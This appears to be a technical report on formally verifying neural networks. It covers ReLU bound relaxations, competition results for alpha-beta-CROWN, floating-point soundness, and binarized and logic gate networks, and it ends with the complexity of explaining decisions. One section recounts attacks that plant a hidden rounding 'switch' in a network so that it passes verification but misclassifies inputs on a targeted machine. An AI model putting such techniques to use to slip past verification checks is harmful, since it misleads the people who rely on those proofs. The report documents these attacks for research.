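If a neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the triangle's sides bound its output to at least 0, at least s, and at most u(s − l)/(u − l). No set of linear inequalities encloses a single ReLU more tightly. In the example above, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so the first outputs at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to exactly 1 because the x terms cancel. The triangle therefore proves the requirement without any split, because it keeps the dependence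 on x that interval bounds discard.

Linear limits aren't always enough. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. To limit it from above, a verifier needs an upper line for the first neuron, which is (x + 1)/2 as before, and a lower line for the second. Any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays below the second neuron's output, so the verifier can choose the slope:

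| Slope a | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

The best slope gives a limit of 0.75, which is too high to prove a requirement of, say, 0.6. If the verifier splits on the first neuron, that neuron outputs exactly x in the "on" case. With a slope of 1 for the second neuron, the limit becomes x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. In the "off" case both neurons output 0. The limit across both cases is therefore 0.5, which matches the network's true maximum and meets the requirement.

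The program alpha-beta-CROWN automates this procedure for large networks. It won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, in all three editions discussed here (2023, 2025 and 2026). The "alpha" part adjusts the slopes of all the lines step by step to tighten the final limit. If the result is still too loose, the program splits on undecided neurons, and the "beta" part includes the condition that each split creates ("this sum is positive") when recalculating the limits. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Computing the limits mostly takes large matrix calculations, which graphics processors do quickly, so the program can work on many cases at once.

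SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competitor, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then computes limits with optimized slopes, but never splits. On the collision-avoidance networks described later, it proved 54 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139 from the same set.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the function is written as a network. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that could be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

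### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition runs every tool on the same problems, with a time limit for each, on computers of equal cost. Seven teams took part in 2023, with ten scored sets of problems, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). By 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

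That total is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Without them, the share is 91%. The results for individual sets are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per problem | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (ReLU) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
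| Aircraft collision avoidance (ReLU) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 classes (ReLU) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 200 classes (ReLU) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier (ReLU) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers (softmax) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

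The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The percentages are also not pass rates on ordinary images, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team removed images that a basic method could verify from both sets of small photographs and from the transformer set. From the transformer set, it also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

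Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, contributed figures that are closer to a pass rate. He trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make robustness provable, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%). Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with pixel changes of up to 2/255:

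| Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network is more accurate on unaltered images but has lower verified accuracy. It could still be the more robust of the two, because if every unsettled image turned out to be robust, its verified accuracy would be about 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the other network. A designer who needs proofs might choose the narrower network because of the verifier's limits, and give up 1.8 points of clean accuracy. This is an auditability tax within ReLU networks, with no change of activation function. At changes of up to 8/255, the standard-width design had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% verified accuracy, and only 1.34% of the images were unsettled.

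Verifiers are still improving. In 2025 the alpha-beta-CROWN team added a method that discards parts of a case once it has ruled out a violation there. The team reports in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this can cut total running time by more than half on one class of control problems. Any measured difference in verification time between two architectures therefore depends on which verifier was used and in what year.

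### Whether to trust a "holds" answer

The competition checks counterexamples, but it did not require tools to supply checkable evidence for their proofs. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. The organizers discourage guessing by giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

The transformer problems show the weakness of this arrangement. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had filtered out most images with counterexamples, so this set can't reliably expose false proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT might have a better method for transformers, but it was also penalized for ten answers on other problems. In 2023, another verifier, Marabou, gave unsound results on the same kind of network. Brix and colleagues report that the optimization program it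 relied on could answer "infeasible", meaning that no violation exists, on problems where counterexamples were expected.

One set of 60 problems tests for this directly by including counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. On this set, alpha-beta-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, received eight. Vibecheck received no penalties anywhere in the main track, including on this set, and placed second overall with 3,108 problems settled. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

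Penalties can reveal errors but can't show that none remain. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal. Yang and colleagues' solver and checker already provide such proofs for binarized networks, though the networks are smaller than the largest ones here.

### Smooth functions

A verifier can still enclose a curved activation function between two lines. Splitting the range of the neuron's sum into narrower ranges makes the lines fit better, but the function remains curved within each range.

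For example, when GELU's input ranges from −1 to 1, the best upper line joins the two ends of the curve, and the largest gap between the line and the curve is 0.34. If the verifier splits the range at 0, the largest gap falls to about 0.075 in each half, and splitting each half again reduces it to about 0.023. For ReLU, the largest gap over the same range starts at 0.5, but a single split at 0 removes it.

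This often does no harm in practice. If the network satisfies a requirement with some margin, enough splits will make the bounds tight enough to prove it. If it violates the requirement by a clear margin, a search can find a counterexample. But splitting can't prove that a network meets the requirement when its output exactly reaches the permitted limit, because the enclosing lines always leave a small gap.

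Verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, so it may take very long, but a complete verifier always finishes. For smooth networks, it may be impossible to write a complete verifier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to one the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about real numbers is true, if the statement uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He then asked whether this is still possible if statements may also use the exponential function.

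Isac and colleagues proved that an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists if and only if one exists for verifying networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a similar S-shaped curve) and a logarithmic version of ReLU. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also handle verification, because all of these functions can be defined using exponentials. The converse is more surprising, because verification only concerns whether an input with certain properties exists. But logicians had already shown that every statement in Tarski's extended language can be rewritten in that form. When Isac and colleagues published their result, Tarski's question was still open, and they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for smooth networks.

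The theorem does not cover GELU, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function Φ, a function outside the set it considers. Softmax is built from exponentials, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would cover it. The difference in difficulty between ReLU and sigmoid networks also disappears when a verifier only has to compute a network's largest output to within a fixed tolerance, because the problem is then NP-complete for both.

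Competition results suggest that verifiers can handle smooth functions when a network has few of them or few of its inputs vary. In 2023 the alpha-beta-CROWN team extended its splitting method from ReLU to general curved functions. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 72 problems about digit classifiers that include sigmoid neurons, and 68 of 69 about networks for electrical power systems that combine ReLU with sigmoid, sine and cosine.

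Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. Besides applying softmax, they multiply computed values by one another, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. Each product is another curved function that the verifier must enclose. The two transformers in the competition classify CIFAR-10 images. The alpha-beta-CROWN team made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and three attention heads (the units that weigh different parts of the input against each other). The team also replaced the usual normalization, which depends on each input, with batch normalization, which does not. The networks have clean accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21%. Even with these simplifications and pixel changes limited to 1/255, alpha-beta-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the problems in 100 seconds each. These networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters,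 while language models have billions.

### The program that runs is not the network in the proof

Proofs about exact real numbers can fail for the deployed program because computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup>. The common 64-bit format can't store 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 and rounds it to 2<sup>53</sup>, so working from left to right gives 0. Computing 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, so the order can differ between machines and even between runs.

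Careful rounding in the verifier does not solve this. Suppose a verifier calculates lower and upper limits for the sum, always rounding outwards. If it subtracts first, every step is exact and both limits are 1. A deployed program that adds first outputs 0, which is outside those limits. The limits are correct for the true sum but not for the value that the program computes. Some tools, such as PyRAT, are designed to account for rounding on ordinary processors. Szász and colleagues argue that this kind of guarantee does not extend to machines where the order of operations can vary, and they knew of no verifier that is sound in that setting.

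Three groups have turned numerical errors into attacks. As Szász and colleagues recount, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors inside the verifier's own optimization program. Jia and Rinard (2021), in a paper separate from their work on binarized networks, exploited differences in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks with a hidden switch, a sum like the one above that outputs 0 or 1 depending on the machine. Later layers can use that value to change the network's behaviour completely. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic, so it passes verification, but it misclassifies most inputs on the targeted machine. The attack misled every verifier they tested.

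These attacks require someone to build the network maliciously, or to search for inputs very close to a decision boundary. For a network trained in good faith, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, and a proof with a large enough margin would still hold. But the margin has to exceed the worst rounding error of the actual program, and someone has to prove what that error is.

### Verifying the code itself

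One response is to verify the program that implements the network instead of the mathematical network. Software verifiers already do this for other safety-critical code, following the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were known for most problems, and each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per problem.

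On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no definite answer on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC was the best of the tools that made no errors, with 162 correct answers. Success fell quickly as the problems grew:

| Problems | Average share answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Single network layers, with 2 to 10 values | 42% |
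| Single activation functions, including GELU | 25% |
| Small networks built for the test | 6–10% |
| Trained control networks | 3% |
| Networks that predict how a physical system evolves | 0% |

ESBMC can be roughly compared with verifiers that assume exact arithmetic on one type of problem, because both VNN-COMP and Manino and colleagues turned logic puzzles into ReLU networks. ESBMC solved 16 of its 96 problems, including all of those with five logical variables and four of those with eight. In VNN-COMP, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 problems, which had up to 100 variables, each in about 100 seconds or less. The gap is very large, although the puzzles differed and alpha-beta-CROWN had a graphics processor.

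The tests also give some idea of how often rounding matters in ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated existing control and prediction networks into C and reran the counterexamples that real-number verifiers had found. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. This is reassuring, but the tests didn't measure how many proofs would still hold after the translation.

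Smooth functions cause extra difficulty here too, because the C standard does not fully specify how library functions such as the exponential round. Sigmoid, softmax and GELU rely on these library functions, whereas ReLU needs only a comparison with zero. Rounding can also remove basic properties of a function. Softsign, x/(|x| + 1), should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of a standard mathematical library with each problem, most of CBMC's errors on problems that use library functions disappeared, but the total number of correct answers hardly changed.

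The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 problems. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten incorrect answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave no incorrect answers. Manino and colleagues conclude that verifying networks at this level is possible in principle but that the tools aren't ready for it.

### How far whole numbers avoid the problem

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large to store, so proofs about binarized networks with integer thresholds also hold for the deployed program. Proofs also hold for deployed logic gate networks, which do no arithmetic before the final count.

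This only works if the entire program uses integers. Two of the three binarized traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP still contain hundreds or thousands of real-valued parameters from batch normalization. If an engineer converts these into integer thresholds, the proof applies to the converted program. The steps that turn a camera image or sensor reading into bits may also use floating-point arithmetic, and a proof about the network does not cover them.

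The benefit comes from the arithmetic, not the step neurons. A ReLU network can also run on whole numbers or in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the decimal point and so limits each rounding error. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold for deployed networks. But bit-exact proofs about such networks require the much larger formulas described earlier for eight-bit networks.

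## How much accuracy is lost, and how much verification time is saved?

In the most direct comparison available, binarized networks were hundreds to thousands of times faster to verify than ReLU networks of the same layout. On unaltered images, their accuracy was about 1 to 3 percentage points lower for handwritten digits and 3 to 15 points lower for small colour photographs. The comparison dates from 2020, and both ReLU networks and their verifiers have improved a great deal since.

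### Binarized and ReLU networks of the same layout

Jia and Rinard made the comparison using two layouts from Xiao and colleagues' 2019 work on ReLU networks. The small layout has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The large layout has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Xiao and colleagues trained their networks to resist attacks, and made them easier to verify by encouraging each ReLU neuron to stay on or stay off for all permitted inputs. Jia and Rinard trained binarized versions with their own methods and copied the ReLU results from the earlier paper.

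Each pair of figures in the table lists the binarized network first and the ReLU network second. The solver had up to 120 seconds per image and never timed out on a binarized network.

| Dataset and permitted change | Layout | Clean accuracy (%) | Verified accuracy (%) | Seconds per image | ReLU timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.44 / 98.68 | 89.29 / 94.33 | 0.016 / 5.5 | 0.05% |
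| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.46 / 98.95 | 91.68 / 95.6 | 0.11 / 157 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.31 / 97.33 | 66.42 / 80.68 | 0.015 / 7.1 | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.36 / 97.54 | 77.59 / 59.6 | 0.12 / 204 | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.58 / 61.12 | 26.13 / 45.93 | 0.027 / 66 | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.35 / 61.41 | 30.49 / 41.4 | 0.175 / 366 | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.75 / 40.45 | 18.93 / 20.27 | 0.033 / 61 | 2.47% |
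| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.00 / 42.81 | 22.55 / 19.8 | 0.178 / 422 | 5.4% |

The time saved can make it practical to check a full test set. Checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about half an hour at 0.175 seconds per image, but six weeks on one machine at 366 seconds per image. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues tested their large networks on only the first 1,000 images.

Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy of binarized and ReLU networks comparable in most cases. This is fair for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but elsewhere it overstates how well the binarized networks do. With the small layout on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier could guarantee a correct answer on 46% of images for the ReLU network but only 26% for the binarized network.

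In the same paper, a small binarized network trained without any defence against attacks reached 55.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The small ReLU network was about six points more accurate, even though it had been trained to withstand changes of 2/255, so binarization by itself lowered accuracy in this layout. Without a defence, the large binarized network reached 63.18% with the threshold penalty, slightly above the robust ReLU network's 61.41%. Its accuracy fell to 47.35% when it also had to withstand changes of 2/255, so most of the loss in the large layout appeared only when the binarized network had to be robust as well.

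### Why the binarized network sometimes came out ahead

The binarized network has the higher verified accuracy in two rows of the table, both for the large layout. The verifier often ran out of time on the large ReLU networks, and images it didn't settle count as unverified. If all of those images were robust, the large ReLU network's verified accuracy would be 83.7% on MNIST at 0.3 and 25.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the binarized network's in both cases. The ReLU network was also more accurate under attack in all eight comparisons, including these two (93.25% against 87.90% on MNIST, and 28.69% against 26.41% on CIFAR-10). The ReLU networks may well have been more robust, even though the verifier of the time couldn't prove it.

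The lead at 8/255 is also small. The binarized network was 2.75 points ahead, but the ReLU network's 19.8% was measured on only 1,000 test images, which gives it a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Without extra training on the verifier's counterexamples, the binarized network's verified accuracy was 20.08%, almost level with the ReLU network's. That training still counts in favour of binarized networks, because it is practical only with a fast verifier.

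In three of the four settings, the small ReLU network had higher verified accuracy than the large one because the verifier could finish more often, so a designer who wanted a ReLU network might choose the small layout. When each kind of network uses the layout that gave it the best verified accuracy, the ReLU network leads by 3.9 points on MNIST at 0.1, 3.1 points on MNIST at 0.3 and 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the binarized network leads by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In these comparisons, verifying the binarized network was between 60 and 1,400 times faster.

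### How the comparison has aged

The two sets of times come from different papers and probably from different computers, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a several-hundredfold difference. The choice of ReLU verifier matters more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier took 366 seconds per image for the large ReLU network, and spent 336 of them setting up the problem before the solver began its search. On MNIST at 0.1, setup took all but 0.3 of the 157 seconds.

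Setup was slow because the verifier had to recalculate the limits on the hidden neurons' sums for every image. A binarized network's formula depends on the weights, so the verifier can build most of it once and reuse it. Current ReLU verifiers calculate the limits on graphics processors, so setup time has probably fallen the most. No one seems to have published a rerun of these networks with a current verifier, so the current ratio is unknown.

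The ReLU networks themselves have improved too. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 figures below, which are for the standard-width networks that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to VNN-COMP.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized, large layout (2020) | 47.35% | 30.49% | 35.00% | 22.55% |
| ReLU, small layout (2019) | 61.12% | 45.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |
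| ReLU, standard width (2026) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Compared with the 2026 networks, the binarized network is about 36 points behind on both measures at 2/255 and 13 points behind in verified accuracy at 8/255, where it previously led. This comparison is unfair to binarized networks because the 2026 networks have a different design and benefit from years of better training methods, and their verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. Binarized networks might also have improved with the same effort. But an engineer choosing between published results today would face roughly this gap.

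Every network in the table lost clean accuracy because it was made robust or easy to verify, so these figures don't measure the loss against an unrestricted network. Ordinary networks trained only for accuracy exceed 99% on CIFAR-10. Most of the gap between 99% and 47% therefore comes from causes other than binary neurons.

### Making binarized networks easier without losing accuracy

Some changes make a binarized network easier to verify with almost no loss of accuracy. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes by investigating which features of these networks slow down a SAT solver (*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*). They assumed that designers would accept changes to training only if accuracy did not suffer.

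One problem is that a standard binarized network has no zero weights, so every neuron counts over all of its inputs. Narodytska and colleagues therefore set weights close to zero to exactly zero, a method BinMask later improved on. They chose the cut-off from the weights of a standard binarized network they had already trained.

Another problem is that a neuron's output usually isn't known in advance. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the statements "not a", "not b" and "c" are true, and the solver has already set a to true. If the output were also set to 1, the solver could deduce that b is false and c is true. While the output is unknown, it can't deduce either value and has to guess. Nearly all the constraints in the formula have this form, so the solver often makes many guesses before it reaches a conflict.

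Narodytska and colleagues also noticed that neurons in the same layer count over the same inputs, so the formula could share parts of their counts. But under standard training, neurons have few weight patterns in common, so little can be shared.

The paper's changes to training made both verification and estimating how many counterexamples exist more than 10 to 20 times faster than in earlier work. The paper reports no loss of accuracy, but its baseline is another binarized network, so this result doesn't measure the accuracy gap between binarized and ordinary networks.

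Part of that gap came from how the inputs were encoded. The 2020 network reached 95.2% on MNIST with about 20,000 non-zero weights and one bit per pixel. Jia and Rinard reached 97.14% with the same layout and about 18,000 non-zero parameters. They rounded each pixel's brightness in steps of 0.1 and added a rescaling step to the last layer. Some of the accuracy that early binarized networks lost could therefore be recovered while keeping binary neurons.

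### Traffic signs

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three binarized networks to recognize 43 kinds of German road sign, which is closer to a safety-critical task than sorting digits. They also tested two of the networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes that the datasets share. Brix and colleagues give these figures:

| Input image | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters |
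|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% | 1,772,896 | 2,368 |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% | 904,288 | 832 |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 81.54% | not tested | not tested | 1,005,584 | 0 |

The only fully binary network is about 15 percentage points less accurate than the best one. It also takes smaller images as input and has a different layout, so the whole difference can't be attributed to its lack of real-valued parameters.

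The networks have been part of VNN-COMP since 2023. For each network, the problem set takes three test images and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. This gives 45 problems in all, each with a 480-second limit. In 2023, alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 42 of them, Marabou to 19 and PyRAT to 8. No tool proved any property. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT 1, and again no tool proved any property. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because in 2026 the organizers stopped allowing a tolerance when they checked whether a counterexample obeyed the input limits.

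If 42 of the 45 properties are false, a perfect verifier could have proved at most three, so the lack of proofs does not necessarily mean that the verifiers failed. The results mainly show that binary neurons do not make a network robust. They also show that support for step neurons is patchy among general-purpose tools, since ten of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition settled none of the problems.

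Jia and Rinard's solver did not take part in either year, and its speed on their networks might not carry over to the traffic-sign networks. The largest of these has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 input values. If each can change by up to 15 levels in either direction and the verifier does no rounding, a thermometer code needs 30 bits per value, or 368,640 bits in total. With Jia and Rinard's coarse rounding, each input value adds at most one free bit, so a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, adds at most 3,072.

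### Policies for video games

In *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) trained binarized networks to play seven Atari video games. Each network receives four consecutive frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and estimates the future reward of each possible action. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Replacing the ordinary network with a binarized one without changing the training method failed almost completely. In Breakout, the average score fell from 163 to 2.8, close to the 1.1 from random play. Lazarus and Kochenderfer then used a second network with real-valued weights to calculate the targets that the binarized network learns from, and added two convolutional layers. The table shows the average scores with the new training method, before and after adding the layers.

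| Game | Ordinary network | Binarized, same layout | Binarized, two extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,113 | 807 | 4,019 |
| Breakout | 163 | 67 | 156 |
| Enduro | 501 | 33 | 488 |
| Pong | 19 | −4 | 18 |
| Q*bert | 2,017 | 498 | 2,033 |
| Seaquest | 1,707 | 872 | 1,698 |
| Space Invaders | 603 | 353 | 589 |

The larger binarized network scored within 6% of the ordinary one in every game and slightly higher in Q*bert. Despite its extra layers, it needed about 21 times less memory, because binary weights take so little space. The score lost to binarization therefore depends on what a designer holds fixed. Binarizing a network with the same layout removed between 41% and 93% of the score in the six games other than Pong, but there might have been no loss if memory had been held fixed instead.

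Lazarus and Kochenderfer next tried to prove that small changes to the image would not alter the chosen action. They used 50 frames from Q*bert and allowed 30 minutes for each. They proved the property for 39 frames with the binarized network with the original layout, 26 with the larger binarized network, and none with the ordinary network.

The allowed changes were tiny, totaling at most 0.01 across all pixels on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel by two or three levels out of 255. The comparison also used different verifiers, Marabou for the ordinary network and an integer programming method for the binarized ones. Alpha-beta-CROWN has since resolved verification queries on the far larger VGG-16, so the result of zero out of 50 may no longer hold.

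The comparison between the two binarized networks is more informative, because both went through the same verifier. The two extra layers that raised the Q*bert score from 498 to 2,033 also reduced the number of proofs from 39 to 26. Adding neurons can recover the lost performance, but it reduces the verification advantage.

### Logic gate networks

Logic gate networks lose little or no accuracy on small tabular datasets. Kresse and colleagues compared theirs with ordinary neural networks from two earlier studies. Their smallest networks, with 50 gates per layer, were about as accurate as those of Athavale and colleagues (2024), or more so, except on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where matching them took more than 100 gates per layer. On the Adult income and German Credit datasets, accuracy was similar to that of the networks in Biswas and Rajan's 2023 study.

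Evidence on verification time is weaker. Athavale and colleagues reported that most of their checks took less than 60 seconds, but when Kresse and colleagues tried to reproduce them, some took minutes. Kresse and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, so they left out a direct comparison. Biswas and Rajan reported counterexamples and timeouts but no proofs of fairness. However, their definition of fairness ignored the network's confidence, which made it harder to satisfy than the one used for the logic gate networks.

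These datasets have 7 to 16 features, and none contains images. The choice of encoding may also have reduced accuracy. For German Credit, Kresse and colleagues divided each numerical feature into at most 5 ranges instead of 20. Coarser ranges shorten the formula but discard information, and they did not measure how this affected accuracy.

Classifying images takes far more gates. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2024) reports 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network of 61 million gates. This is well above the accuracy of the binarized networks in the 2020 comparison, but those had to withstand attacks, while Petersen and colleagues trained for accuracy alone. Kresse and colleagues verified networks of at most 900 gates and name complex image classification as future work. Their short verification times therefore come from networks that are smaller than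 the CIFAR-10 network by a factor of almost 70,000 or more.

### Binary outputs with real-valued weights

Binarized networks restrict both the neurons' outputs and the weights, so comparisons with them can't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from each restriction. A threshold network with real-valued weights should be able to do at least as well as a binarized network of the same layout, since the binarized network is a special case of it. But training may not find those better weights, because the step function still has no useful slope.

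The verification advantage would also be smaller. A neuron with weights of −1, 0 and 1 only compares a count of true statements with a threshold, while a neuron with arbitrary weights compares a weighted sum. MiniSatCS, the solver behind the fast results above, handles only counts. An engineer could round the weights to whole numbers and use a solver that accepts them, such as RoundingSat, but the speeds measured for binarized networks would not necessarily apply.

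### ImageNet

Binarized networks are closer in accuracy to ordinary ones on ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class test for large photograph classifiers, than the CIFAR-10 comparison might suggest. ReActNet, a binarized network from 2020, classified 69.4% of test images correctly, about three points less than its real-valued counterpart. *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network Ticket* (Guo et al., 2022) describes a binarized network that reached 80.57%. The best ordinary networks had reached about 91% by then, with much more training data.

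The fast verifiers require strictly binarized networks, but these networks keep some layers in higher precision and have shortcut connections that carry real-valued sums past the binary layers. A later neuron depends on those sums as well as on bits, so its condition no longer reduces to a simple count. Removing the shortcuts would restore the count but probably lower accuracy.

No one appears to have published an exact verification of a binarized network at this scale. Verification of ReLU networks has got further, but the evidence is limited. The VGG-16 result in VNN-COMP covers only 18 problems, too few to give a verified accuracy. The closest figures for a full test set are for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Ladner and colleagues report that the better of Kaulen's two networks reached 41.89% clean accuracy on it, and 28.35%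 verified accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 1/255.

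## Do discrete activations make exact explanations easier to compute?

Binary activations alone do not make exact explanations easier to compute in the worst case. The standard questions about why a network gave a particular answer are as hard to answer for networks of step neurons as for ReLU networks. Limiting how the features combine helps more, and small integer weights help with some questions.

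### Three questions about a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer fixed questions about their decisions. All inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. The earlier example neuron, which outputs 1 when at least two of the statements "x1", "x2" and "not x3" are true, can illustrate three of the questions. At the input (1, 1, 0), all three statements are true.

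- What is the smallest change that flips the decision? One flip still leaves two true statements, so it takes two.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason? Two features are enough, such as x1 = 1 and x3 = 0, but no single feature is.
- If only some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest ("completions") give a particular output? With x1 = 1, three of the four combinations of x2 and x3 give 1.

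If a bank's model refuses a loan, the first answer is the least the applicant would have to change to get a different decision, and the second is the set of facts that settled the refusal. The third is how strongly a few of those facts favour a refusal on their own.

A related question is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues proved how hard all four are for three types of model:

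| Question | Decision diagram | Single threshold neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here never test the same feature twice on one path, and they include decision trees. The complexity classes mean the following:

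- Polynomial time: a program can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- NP: a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as a list of flips that changes the decision.
- coNP: a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as a completion that changes the output.
- Σ₂ᵖ: the problem asks whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a small set of features, and the responses are all the values of the others.
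- #P: the problem is to count solutions instead of finding one.

A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. Unless P = NP, no program solves any of the complete problems in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and #P harder still.

Exact explanations are mostly easy to compute for decision diagrams because a program can work upwards from the ends of the branches, storing one number per node. To find the smallest change that alters the answer, it stores the fewest flips needed to reach the other answer from each node. For a single neuron, the program ranks the features by how strongly they support the output and keeps the strongest until the rest can't reverse it. Counting is harder for a single neuron because its weights can be arbitrary numbers, so a program may have to distinguish a huge number of possible sums. If the weights are small whole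 numbers, many combinations share the same sum and counting is quick.

### Why step neurons do not change the class

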